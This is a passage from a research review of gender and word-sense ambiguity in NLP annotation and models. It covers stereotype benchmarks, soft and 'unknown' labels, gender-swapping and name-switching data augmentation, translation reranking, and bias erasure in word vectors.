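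Merzlyakova and colleagues also had the models rate statements such as "David is the scientist" on scales from agreement to disagreement. Gemma strongly supported the stereotype in 24.4% of its ratings and went to the opposite extreme about as often, so its average bias was only −0.1%. A person without enough information would probably have chosen the middle of the scale.

On the questions that supplied the answer, Mistral and Llama leaned towards the stereotype by 8.3% and 6.6% in multiple choice, and all three models were within one point of zero in free text. Overriding a supplied answer was therefore a smaller problem for these models than guessing when none was supplied.

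Marcuzzi and colleagues removed the "unknown" option from BBQ and found that their five models leaned towards the stereotype by 6% to 24% on the unaltered gender questions. A forced choice shows which way a model would guess, but not whether it would have guessed if it could decline. Likewise, when a guideline offers only "male" and "female", an annotator's label doesn't show whether they would have declined to choose.

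The wording around a question also affects which pronoun a model chooses. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models choose neutral pronouns more often, and "he" less often, when the prompt suggests that gender bias is being tested. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) turned Winogender's sentences into a choice between a masculine and a feminine pronoun, and every model's choices changed with the surrounding text. A single benchmark score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model guesses gender in ordinary use.

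### What harm the evidence documents

Misgendering is the best documented of these harms because it appears in the output. When mBART refers to married women with the masculine "li", the Italian text misdescribes them whether or not anyone complains. The same is true when a model uses "he" for a technician whose pronoun is "they".

There is also good evidence that error rates are unequal. Both models that Rescigno and colleagues tested changed women into men more often than men into women. People whose pronoun is "they" or "xe" get worse results than people whose pronoun is "he". *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adds that most of the models it tested on WinoBias had less reliable confidence estimates for female pronouns than for male ones. Letting a system act only when it is confident would therefore not protect men and women equally.

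If the results of Marcuzzi and colleagues carry over to real writing, people who write English as a second language get more stereotyped answers than native speakers do. The experiment used artificial mistakes, and nobody checked how closely they resemble the mistakes learners make.

None of these tests followed people who relied on a system's output, so a gap on a benchmark does not show that anyone lost a job or received worse care. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders in ordinary documents from OntoNotes, the accuracy of their neural system fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, although its gap on the harder WinoBias sentences was more than 20 points. Ordinary documents usually have other cues that make the stereotype unnecessary.

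A stereotyped reading of pronouns also does not predict how a model will treat people when it makes decisions. In another test, Marcuzzi and colleagues had their five models choose whether a man or a woman should receive a benefit or opportunity. All five favoured women, including Llama, which had the largest WinoBias gap in favour of the stereotype.

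## Labels that record uncertainty

BBQ can reward a system for answering "unknown" only because its gold labels include "unknown" as a correct answer. Most datasets' gold labels have no such option. An annotation project can add one, or it can let annotators record several readings, a probability for each reading, or the reasons for their choice.

"Smith, the surgeon, arrived late" does not indicate Smith's gender, and the pike in "The museum has a pike above the door" could be a fish or a weapon. Suppose the more common reading of each sentence has a probability of 60%.

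| Kind of label | The surgeon | The pike |
|---|---|---|
| Most-likely rule | male | fish |
| "Unknown" or a more general label | person, gender unknown | object |
| Several labels | male or female | fish or weapon |
| Soft label | 0.6 male, 0.4 female | 0.6 fish, 0.4 weapon |
| Single label with a flag | male (guess) | fish (guess) |

### "Unknown" and more general labels

An underspecified label works well for the surgeon, because "person, gender unknown" is true and omits only what the sentence doesn't specify. No such label works as well for the pike. A stuffed fish and a weapon have little in common beyond being objects, and a system that learned only that the pike was an object couldn't translate the sentence. Broader labels work better for words such as "generous", whose senses overlap.

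*A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) describes a large project in which annotators drew a box around every person in a set of photographs and labeled the person's appearance as predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown. The project left out "non-binary" because nobody can see gender identity in a picture. *Data Cards* (2022), which proposes a standard summary for datasets, uses this project as an example and reports that annotators chose "unknown" for 39.5% of people, typically those who were farther away or partly hidden.

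COCO's gender labels come from captions, whose writers weren't given an option to record uncertainty about gender. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) compared the labels of 5,413 COCO images with new judgments of each person in them. The old and new labels agreed on 66.3% of the images and contradicted each other on 1.4%. For the other 32.3%, no single gender label was reliable. Some of those images show people of different genders, so missing cues explain only some of the unreliable labels.

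### Several labels

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) contrasts forced choice with asking annotators to select every reasonable option. Under forced choice, an annotator who rules out the weapon reading and one who finds both readings reasonable may both choose "fish". If asked to select every reasonable option, the first would select only "fish" and the second would select both.

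For the surgeon, "male or female" is almost the same as "unknown", but it wrongly excludes people who are neither. For the pike, a set of labels is much more informative than "object". A set doesn't record the odds, though, so a 60:40 case looks the same as a 95:5 case. It also doesn't show whether only one reading is right or both are, as with "lost" in the example of the woman who lost her coat and her temper. A guideline could have annotators write "or" when only one reading is right and "and" when both are.

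Sometimes the choice between readings doesn't change what a text means. *EmbiText* (Sheikh and Hardmeier, 2025) discusses the example "The bird sang the nursery rhyme beautifully. It made everyone in the ..." where "it" can refer to the bird or to the singing. The dataset preserves this ambiguity because a forced choice would add a distinction that the writer probably never made.

### What a model learns from soft labels

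Suppose that ten annotators read the sentence about Smith, and six write "male" and four "female". A majority vote stores "male", while a soft label stores 0.6 and 0.4. Training usually penalises a model's prediction with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

Here p is the label's probability for "male" and q is the model's. If the label is simply "male", p is 1 and the second term disappears.

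| Model's probability for "male" | Loss with the label "male" | Loss with 0.6 male, 0.4 female |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

More confidence in "male" always lowers the loss under the single label, while under the soft label the loss is lowest at 60%. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's internal score for "male" is q − p, where q is the probability the model gives "male" and p is the probability in the label. When the model is at 90%, the slope is −0.1 for the single label, so training raises the score further. For the soft label it is +0.3, so training lowers the score.

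A system that must name one gender will still answer "male" when the probability of that reading is 60%. But labels that record uncertainty give its developer an accurate probability, so the developer can make the system answer "unknown" when no reading is probable enough.

Single labels can teach a model the same proportion if they vary across similar cases. Among 100 similar surgeons, 60 labels of "male" and 40 of "female" average to the same target of 0.6 and 0.4. The most-likely rule removes this variation, and collecting more labels doesn't restore it. If all ten annotators think Smith is probably a man and follow the rule, the soft label is 1 for "male" and 0 for "female". Soft labels therefore can't help until the project drops the rule.

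An annotation project could ask each annotator for a probability, which needs only one person per item. In *Learning with Confidence*, de Vries and Thierens (2025) tested soft labels made from confidence scores, including scores with four kinds of miscalibration that affect human annotators. Methods trained on soft labels beat those trained on single labels in most settings. On a real dataset, the soft-label methods predicted the single labels as well as the single-label methods did and gave more accurate confidence estimates.

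Developers can also keep the annotators' proportions and draw a fresh label from them on each pass through the training data. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove that this gives the same average loss as soft labels. They tested it on small photographs with about 50 human judgments each. On new pictures, the loss against the annotators' proportions was 0.728 after training on majority votes, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.505 with fresh draws. In a smaller comparison, keeping each drawn label for 50 passes raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669, probably because the model had time to memorise the labels. A project that draws one label at random and stores it permanently would therefore lose much of the benefit.

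### Soft labels against majority votes

In most experiments, soft labels make a model's probabilities more accurate and leave its top answers about as accurate as before. The table uses KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the annotators' proportions exactly. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a whole language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

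| Task | KL divergence: majority | KL divergence: soft | Accuracy: majority | Accuracy: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (Singh and colleagues) | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness (Singh and colleagues) | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Ambiguous photographs (Singh and colleagues) | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Inference (Kohli) | 0.226 | 0.136 | 76.9% | 77.8% |

Only the accuracy gain in the top row is statistically significant. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but their own figures average about 20%. Accuracy gains can be larger on ambiguous items. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) first gave images new majority labels and then soft labels, to separate the benefit of correcting mistakes from the benefit of recording uncertainty. On a dataset of ambiguous images,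 the soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points to accuracy.

A simpler alternative is label smoothing, which moves the same small share of probability from the chosen label to the others on every item. Kohli tried five strengths. The best reduced KL divergence to 0.175, but none helped the model identify which items divided people. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement stayed below 0.49, compared with 0.64 for soft labels. Smoothing would reduce a model's certainty about Smith, but it would reduce it equally about a surgeon whom the text calls "she".

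The strongest challenge to soft labels comes from Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*. Five people had rated how severe each of 9,553 bullying comments was, and they all chose the same level for only 4.1% of them. The table shows the squared error of a model's probabilities against those ratings:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Train on majority votes | 0.294 |
| Then reduce overconfidence, using majority votes only | 0.182 |
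| Or adjust probabilities to the annotators' proportions | 0.144 |
| Train on soft labels, then adjust | 0.137 |
| Best possible with five ratings per comment | 0.069 |

Most of the gain came from adjusting a finished model, and retraining it on soft labels added little. Reducing overconfidence also gave most of the gain on two other datasets. Kohli found almost no benefit from reducing overconfidence, but the model in that study was already barely overconfident.

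The adjustment has the same weakness as soft labels when annotators follow the most-likely rule. If every surgeon whose gender the text doesn't indicate is labeled "male", adjusting a model to those labels will reinforce its certainty that such surgeons are male. The developer needs at least some labels from annotators who didn't follow the rule.

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition shows how well systems can predict the proportions. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report results from 15 teams on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. The score adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual proportions, or, for ratings on a scale, measures how far the predictions would have to shift. Lower is better:

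| Dataset | Same typical proportions for every item | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 |
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 |
| Paraphrase | 3.231 | 0.983 |
| Inference | 0.595 | 0.233 |

The three teams that ranked highest overall first predicted how each annotator would answer and then combined the answers. This method requires keeping each annotator's labels, and it may not work for new annotators, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition shows that disagreement is partly predictable, but it doesn't show that soft labels are the best way to learn it, because it didn't compare them with majority votes.

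Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that disagreement between annotators can reflect subjectivity or several plausible answers instead of noise. If people disagree about whether a joke is ironic, their disagreement may be the most accurate description available. In the surgeon example, however, Smith has a gender, and six votes out of ten for "male" are only evidence of what annotators expect.

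### AmbiStory: rating each sense

In *AmbiStory*, Gehring and Roth (2025) had people rate word senses instead of choosing between them. The dataset has 1,899 very short stories and about 19,000 ratings. In one story, a couple whose garden is running out of fruit "went out for a date". In one version they go to a Hawaiian restaurant, in another they go to a supermarket because there were no dates to pick, and a third version has no ending. At least five annotators rated each sense in each version from 1 (inconceivable) to 5 (certain). They saw only the sense they were rating.

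Because annotators rate each sense separately, the ratings needn't add up to a fixed total. The fish and the weapon could each get a 4 if both fit well, or a 2 if neither does. A soft label would be 0.5 and 0.5 in either case. The same method would work for gender, with annotators rating how plausible it is that Smith is a woman.

The ratings changed with context. Adding an ending changed a sense's average rating by 0.80 points, and ratings differed by 1.18 points between the two endings of a story. But annotators still tended to give definite ratings. About half of all ratings were 1 or 5, and the middle rating was the least common, at 15%.

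Rarer senses also got lower ratings. For "The blankets in the hotel were pretty lousy", every annotator gave "very bad" a 5 but "infested with lice" a 2 or 3. Across the dataset, the correlation between a sense's rating and its frequency in SemCor was small but highly significant. Some of this is reasonable, since a sense's frequency is evidence of the intended meaning when the context gives little information. But Gehring and Roth think annotators sometimes forget rare senses altogether, and a graded scale doesn't fix that. The scale does keep the "infested with lice" reading in the data with a rating of 2 or 3, whereas recording only the most likely reading would remove it.

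Models can learn from such ratings. Training on AmbiStory raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's ratings and the human averages from 0.46 to 0.73, on words that weren't in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, the best model not trained on the dataset, reached 0.77, and the most typical human raters reached 0.83. SemEval, a series of language-technology competitions, used the dataset for a 2026 task. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports 0.73 on that task for GPT-4o with a structured prompt.

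### Labels that record their evidence

A single label with a flag requires the least work from everyone. The annotator still writes "male" for Smith but marks it as a guess, so a parser that needs one answer can use the label. If the text calls a surgeon "she", the annotator would write "female" and record the pronoun as the cue.

Flags on guessed labels let researchers undo the distortion. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 people, the most-likely rule labeled 680 people as men, including 200 guesses. Without flags, a researcher would see only that 68% are men. With flags, the researcher can set the guesses aside and count 480 men among the other 800 people, which gives the true share of 60%. Even if the share of men is different among the 200 people without cues, the share in the whole dataset must lie between 48% (if none of the 200 are men) and 68% (if all of them are).

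Some projects collect a written reason with each label. In the competition's paraphrase and inference data, four annotators explained every choice. For the inference data, they then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid, which helps to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. This took 7,732 extra judgments for only 500 items. The explanations also helped the competing systems, and the three that best predicted individual annotators' choices on these datasets all used them. However, annotators may invent a reason after choosing a label.

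### Cheap changes to procedure

Other changes take little effort and leave the labels as they are. One is to shuffle the options for each item, as the Princeton team planned to do with WordNet's senses, so that annotators who favour the top of the list don't always choose the same reading.

Hiding names, pronouns and titles makes sense when the label has nothing to do with gender, such as a rating of a biography's quality. It doesn't suit coreference, where annotators often need pronouns and names as evidence, as Cao and Daumé's experiment showed.

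A guideline's examples can also discourage guessing. The photograph project included pictures of women with short hair among its examples to counter stereotypes. Such examples may work better than ones that mostly contain "he", but nobody seems to have tested how much they change the labels.

An audit can measure how often annotators fall back on the default. Wang and colleagues audited COCO after it had been annotated, and recommend clearer guidance and removing gender labels where nobody could determine the gender. Replacing those labels with "unknown" would keep the people in the data. To audit a project in progress, a manager could take passages that state a person's gender, delete the cues and mix the passages in with the rest. Any "male" or "female" label on these passages is then a guess. Because the manager knows the true genders, the audit also shows whether annotators guess "male"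 more often than the base rate justifies, which the COCO figures could not show.

The project should then publish the result. If users know that 39.5% of the gender labels are "unknown", and which people those labels describe, they can judge whether the rest are representative. Reporting the share of labels that came from a default would be equally useful.

### Which objections have evidence

Cost is a real objection to soft labels. As Bisharat and colleagues note, five labels per item cost five times as much as one. Kohli measured what extra annotators add, taking 100 per item as the full benefit:

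| Annotators per item | Gain in matching the proportions | Gain in identifying ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A handful of annotators is therefore enough to get the proportions roughly right, but not to learn which items are ambiguous. Bisharat and colleagues had five, and their models were barely better than chance at spotting contested comments even after training on soft labels. Adjusting a finished model, however, worked as well with one label per comment as with five. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a project with a limited budget should collect more labels per item or label more items. Cost is hardly an objection to "unknown" labels and flags, which need no extra annotators.

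The objection about agreement is weaker. Two annotators who independently write "male" for 60% of people with no gender cue, and "female" for the rest, agree 52% of the time, whereas under the most-likely rule they always agree. But an "unknown" label would also give perfect agreement if both noticed the missing cue. Forced choice doesn't guarantee agreement. Raters who had to pick one level of bullying severity reached 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while AmbiStory's raters, who gave graded ratings, reached 0.51. The tasks are too different for this to show that graded ratings improve agreement.

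Uncertain labels complicate scoring. A standard measure of calibration treats the majority vote as the truth, and by that measure Kohli's model trained on majority votes (0.036) looks better than the one trained on soft labels (0.098). The competition's organisers abandoned cross-entropy for scoring because it can behave counterintuitively, but their replacement, which adds up the gaps between predicted and labelled proportions, can favour always giving the most likely answer. Suppose that a system can't distinguish between 100 surgeons, and that annotators unanimously labelled 60 of them male and 40 female. The system gets an average score of 0.96 if it answers "60% male" every time, and a better score of 0.80 if it answers "100% male". Squaring the gaps before adding them makes "60% male" the best answer.

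One of the original arguments against underspecification is that it makes inference difficult. That argument still rests on logic, and none of the experiments here tested how much the difficulty hampers a working system. A flag avoids the difficulty by keeping a single reading.

The evidence suggests that annotators use "unsure" options unevenly. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three annotators each judged 200 stories and could answer "unsure" when the text was ambiguous. When asked whether a story was rational, they chose "unsure" for 19.5%, 6% and 0% of the stories. One may have overused the option, or another may have missed every ambiguity. GAP's annotators almost never agreed on "not sure", which suggests underuse. In the photograph project, annotators appropriately used "unknown" mainly for people who were hard to see. None of these projects tested whether hurried annotators use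 the option to avoid work, but a manager could test this by including both passages with deleted cues and passages with the cues intact.

The most serious objection to soft labels is that annotators may share a prejudice, and some evidence supports it. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) describes a picture of a snowboarder whose gender wasn't visible. Two annotators wrote "male", two "female" and one "snowboarder". A soft label would record that doubt. But the paper also reports numerous pictures without clear cues on which the annotators agreed, and the soft labels for those would look as certain as if the person's face were visible. It doesn't count these pictures because they are hard to identify. In the experiments with surnames, about 80% of readers took a character like "Smith" to be a man. Their soft label would be 0.8, and a model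 trained on it would learn their assumption.

Studies of fairness have found modest benefits. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* that training on disagreement made models fairer in some configurations, without any other correction. Bisharat and colleagues examined irony labels from men and women, whose majority votes differed on 26% of items. A model trained on soft labels had lower error than an adjusted model trained on majority votes, at 0.205 versus 0.212 for men's judgments and 0.244 versus 0.249 for women's. The gap between the two groups stayed about the same, because a model that gives one set of probabilities per item can't match both groups where they disagree.

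## Corrections in training and in output

Soft labels, flags and "unknown" options help projects that can still ask annotators questions. But many developers have only a finished dataset, in which the label "male" may be an observation or a guess. They can alter the training data without relabelling it, or keep the trained model and change how it selects its answers.

### Swapping gendered words

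Zhao and colleagues, who built the WinoBias test of stereotypes in coreference, also tried to close the gap they had found with it. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, they added a second copy of the training data with the genders reversed:

1. A program replaces each name with a code, so "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to his house".
2. Online workers rewrite gendered phrases for the opposite gender. Comparing the two versions yields rules such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father".
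3. A program applies the rules throughout the collection, which gives "E1 went to her house". The links between pronouns and people stay the same.
4. The system trains on both copies.

Each occupation now occurs equally often with "he" and "she", so the pronoun's gender no longer helps the system to choose between a carpenter and a housekeeper. The table shows the neural system's scores, out of 100, on the harder type of WinoBias sentence and on ordinary documents from OntoNotes:

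| Training | Stereotyped | Reversed | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 76.0 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Names hidden | 73.5 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
| Names hidden, genders swapped | 65.1 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| The same, with adjusted word vectors | 63.9 | 62.8 | 66.3 |

The adjusted word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, came from an earlier method for removing gender from them. With all the changes, the gap fell from 26.6 points to 1.1, but performance on ordinary documents dropped by 1.4 points, almost entirely because the names were hidden.

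The average of the two WinoBias columns rose only from 62.7 to 63.4, because the system made fewer errors on reversed sentences but nearly as many more on stereotyped ones. WinoBias has equal numbers of both, so the two changes almost cancel out. If 80% of such sentences in real text were stereotyped, the average score on them would fall from about 71 to 64. A developer may still want the change for the sake of fairness, because the original errors fell mainly on people in jobs that are unusual for their gender.

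The procedure itself includes a small most-likely rule, because Zhao and colleagues usually kept the most frequent version when workers had rewritten the same phrase in several ways.

Gender swapping adds a copy of each example with the gender reversed, which has an odd effect on guessed labels. If the task is to label people's gender, the data might contain "Smith, the surgeon, arrived late" with the label "male". The sentence has no gendered word to swap, so the copy has identical text and the label "female". A model trained on both learns that the two labels are equally likely. That is better than false certainty, but it discards any evidence that the odds were, say, 60:40. In coreference, swapping keeps the guess. If an annotator linked "she" to a nurse only because most nurses are women, the copy links "he" to the same nurse. This removes the stereotype from the data but duplicates a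 link that may be wrong.

### Switching names

In *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022) inserted men's and women's names into 30 sentence templates where the name was the only evidence of gender. They then checked whether the German or French word for the person's role had the matching form. In German, three commercial services used the correct form for at least 99% of men's full names, but for only 70% to 86% of women's.

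One cause is that most names are rare, so a system sees too few examples to learn which gender goes with them. The remedy spreads the examples around:

1. Software marks the names in each English sentence and its translation, and pairs them up.
2. A program sorts people's names into male and female by the given name.
3. On every pass through the training data, the program replaces each name, in both languages, with a random one of the same gender.

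One method swaps names in the training sentences. For example, it might replace Al Gore with Jay-Z in "Candidate Al Gore concedes the US election", which leaves the masculine German word for "candidate" correct. With 5.9 million sentence pairs for training, the method raised accuracy on women's names from 51% to 79% and lowered accuracy on men's names from 96% to 93%, without changing general translation quality. With two collections of about 200,000 pairs, accuracy on women's names rose only from 1–2% to 15–16%, so the method is a poor substitute for more data.

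Names also influenced the choice between word senses. When "Alice concocted this plan", a commercial service used a Chinese word for fabricating, but when James did, it used one for formulating. In a system that Wang and colleagues trained themselves, the share of favourable word choices differed by 40 percentage points between the best- and worst-treated celebrities. Name switching cut this to 21 points. (They found little evidence that women generally fared worse than men on this measure.)

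These corrections make a system better at inferring gender from names, which is useful for a name like "Gloria" but dubious for one like "Taylor". The sorting step assigns each name its more likely gender, and the test counts that gender as correct. If the program classifies Taylor as a man's name, it can put a man's name into a sentence with feminine German forms. Wang and colleagues concede that inferring gender from names will never be perfect without further information about the person.

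### Equal shares and true shares

A developer can change the number of training examples for each word sense, but using an equal number for every sense introduces errors of its own.

Take the 1,000 uses of "pike", 800 for the fish and 200 for the weapon. Suppose that the word "old" occurs near 10% of the fish and 20% of the weapons, which makes 80 fish and 40 weapons. If a sentence has no other cue, "fish" is the better answer and is wrong 40 times in 120. A system trained on equal numbers of each sense has seen "old" twice as often with weapons. It answers "weapon" every time and is wrong 80 times. In terms of odds:

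correct odds of fish = 4 (base rate) × ½ (cue) = 2 to 1

odds after equal training = 1 × ½ = 1 to 2

Training on equal numbers of each sense of "pike" does no harm in a sentence about rivers and bait, because a strong cue overrides the base rate, whether natural or balanced. The harm comes when cues are weak or absent, which is also when the most-likely rule takes effect. In those cases, balancing only replaces an excess of fish labels with an excess of weapon labels.

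Restoring the true proportions avoids this. Postma and colleagues, whose second program learns when to reject the most frequent sense, tried it in another experiment from 2016. When they brought the proportions of senses in the training data close to those in the test data, the score rose by 21 points. Getting this gain requires knowing the true proportions, which developers usually don't.

Labels made under the most-likely rule can't supply those proportions, because the rule has already distorted them. In the pike example, it produced 830 fish labels and 170 weapon labels. Suppose a developer learns from another source that the true ratio is 4 to 1, and deletes 150 fish labels at random to get 680 and 170. The ratio is now right, but 30 of the original 830 "fish" were weapons, and about 25 of those remain among the 680. The developer has also lost 150 examples, which can matter more than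 the balance, as it seemed to when GPT-4o was given fewer examples in its prompts.

### Reranking translations

Translation systems commonly draw up a list of candidates and return the most probable. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, kept the model as it was and changed the choice from the list:

1. The system produces 4 or 20 candidates. It can also make a second pass that only varies the gendered words of its best translation, for example "el médico" and "la médica" for a doctor.
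2. A coreference program finds the person to whom the English pronoun refers.
3. Other software finds the words for that person in each candidate and determines their grammatical gender.
4. A candidate gets a point for each word whose gender matches the pronoun. The highest score wins, and the model's own probabilities break ties.

These are the shares of WinoMT sentences with the right gender:

| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
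|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable of 4 candidates | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Reranking 4 candidates | 65.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| Reranking 20 candidates | 72.9% | 60.2% | 57.8% |
| Reranking 20 gendered variants | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |

Scores for general translation quality stayed about the same. Producing gendered variants had almost no effect without reranking, so the models could often write the right form but gave it a lower probability. DiBiMT's tests of ambiguous words had a similar result. Reranking checks each sentence against its own cue, whereas corpus-level constraints would have adjusted the overall proportion of women in the output.

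The method requires extra computing and three additional programs, any of which can be wrong. The coreference program might rely on stereotypes too, although accuracy in German was only 2.4 points higher when Saunders and colleagues supplied the correct person.

Reranking needs a gender cue, so it corrects overriding but not guessing. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a news sentence, with no pronoun, about someone called Calderon who had led the polls in an election. The system chose the masculine German "der". Earlier sentences had established that Calderon should be feminine, and once the program had that information, it picked the candidate with "die". If the text says nothing more about a surgeon, the program has no gender information to match.

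### Leaving the choice to the user

A translator without a gender cue can still show that there is a choice, or it can leave users to correct the default. In *What the Harm?* (2024), 90 people corrected the gender in machine translations, and changing the text to feminine forms took significantly more time and editing than changing it to masculine ones. A masculine default therefore leaves more work for people who need feminine forms.

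Google Translate used to translate the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as masculine and the same sentence about a nurse as feminine. In 2018 it began to show both forms for Turkish sentences and for single English words translated into four languages, according to Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*. The system translated each sentence twice, once for each gender. The two versions often differed in other ways, and the system showed no pair for up to 40% of eligible queries. Google Research's *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* describes a 2020 redesign that instead produces one translation and rewrites its gender.

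In December 2025 Google moved Translate to its Gemini language models, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*. According to its current help pages, Google still offers paired feminine and masculine forms for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, though the feature doesn't work with every Translate option. In English the feminine form comes first because the labels are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't depend on which form is more common. The two forms leave out people who are neither men nor women.

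Sentences about several people need more than two versions. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four, and a sentence about five people would have 32. To avoid writing them all out, the method in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) produces a single translation that gives both forms of each gendered word and links each pair to the secretary or the boss. Choosing a gender for the boss then changes every word linked to the boss.

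Neutral wording removes the need to choose a gender, where the language allows it. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested translation into English from languages such as Turkish and Finnish, whose pronouns have no gender. In contexts of leadership and professional success, Google Translate and an early version of GPT-4 used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. They then trained a smaller, open translation model, mBART-50, on 5,430 examples that used "one" whenever the text left the person's gender open. Its accuracy on their test rose from about 16% to 88%, compared with 35% for GPT-4.

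Part of that lead comes from training the model to use the pronoun the test counts as correct. The model's general translation scores also fell slightly in all six languages, and its English can be stiff. One example describes a king and a queen and then continues, "One is helpful and kind." Zahraei and Emami avoided "they" because it might refer to both.

A neutral rewriter can also work on finished text, but training pairs are hard to find. In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) create them by running gender-fair text through a biased translation model. They then train the rewriter to turn the biased output back into the original.

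The German company DeepL instead asks the user to resolve ambiguities. Its Clarify feature, launched in March 2025, uses the company's own language models to find them and ask the questions (The Star, *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context*, 2025). Many questions concern gender and others concern words with several meanings, so the same tool could ask whether the doctor is a woman and whether the pike is a fish. Danielle Saunders, who led the work on reranking, was its research scientist.

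DeepL's *How we made Clarify* describes two drawbacks of asking users questions. An early prototype took 20 seconds to produce its questions, which the developers have reduced to about two. Users also tire of questions, so the software groups them to avoid asking repeatedly about the same lawyer. In 2026, DeepL's *Clarify* page still lists only English and German. The developers cite customers' increased confidence as evidence of success, but that doesn't measure how many ambiguities the software missed. Asking also fails when the user doesn't know the answer, and someone reading another person's text about Smith may not know it.

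### Bias that remains in word vectors

The WinoBias experiment used word vectors adjusted by an earlier method. This method takes the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" as a gender direction, and removes the component along that direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". "Nurse" then lies equally close to "he" and "she".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this adjustment hides most of the bias without removing it. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original vectors, half male and half female, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the words and tested whether it could predict the original association of the other 4,000, where chance would be 50%. It was right 88.9% of the time with the adjusted vectors, compared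 with 98.3% before the adjustment. For a second method, which separates out gender while the vectors are learned, the figures were 96.5% and 98.7%.

Adjusting the vectors moves "nurse" away from "she" but not from "receptionist" and "caregiver", so gender can still be recovered. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé-sorting program could still learn from such patterns to prefer men. They did not build one, and recovering gender from vectors doesn't prove that a system uses it. In the WinoBias experiment, the same kind of adjusted vectors helped to close the accuracy gap between sentences that match gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them.

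Later methods remove much more, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that strong erasure often discards a large part of the representation, including parts that other tasks need. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) preserves considerably more of this useful information. When it was applied to biographies represented by the language model BERT, gender could be recovered only about 56% of the time, roughly chance for that dataset, while a classifier could still identify 74% of professions. With an earlier method at the same level of erasure, it could identify only 56% to 61%. On LLaMA, a larger model, the new method left 81% of professions identifiable, but gender could still be recovered 63% of the time.

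So the 2019 result no longer holds for every method. But erasing gender is suitable only where gender is irrelevant, as in judging a biography. A translation system that could not represent gender would also lose the "her" that identifies the doctor as a woman.

### Internal measures and behaviour

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether a developer who has adjusted a model's vectors can safely check only the vectors, which takes less work than testing a whole system. They measured bias in the vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares, for instance, how close male and female words are to words about careers and families. They made vectors more or less biased, trained systems for coreference or hate-speech detection on each version, and measured how much the systems' performance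 differed between groups.

Across hundreds of models, no relationship held for every task and language. Coreference came closest, with a moderate correlation for one type of vector but no significant correlation for another. English hate-speech detection showed no overall relationship.

Mismatched measurements caused some of this failure. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both measures and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Even vectors that scored zero on the internal test produced a WinoBias gap of about ten points. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) likewise found that a strong correlation disappeared when the dataset used for the internal measure changed.

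Studies of language models haven't settled whether internal bias predicts biased output. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports a moderate correlation between models' internal gender signal for first names and their biased predictions of occupations. However, the signal missed the bias for "nurse" and suggested one for "physician" that the predictions did not have. Sivakumar and colleagues found much higher correlations, but they compared a model's choices before and after prompting on a single scale, so their results show that the earlier choices predict the later ones, not that internal signals predict either.

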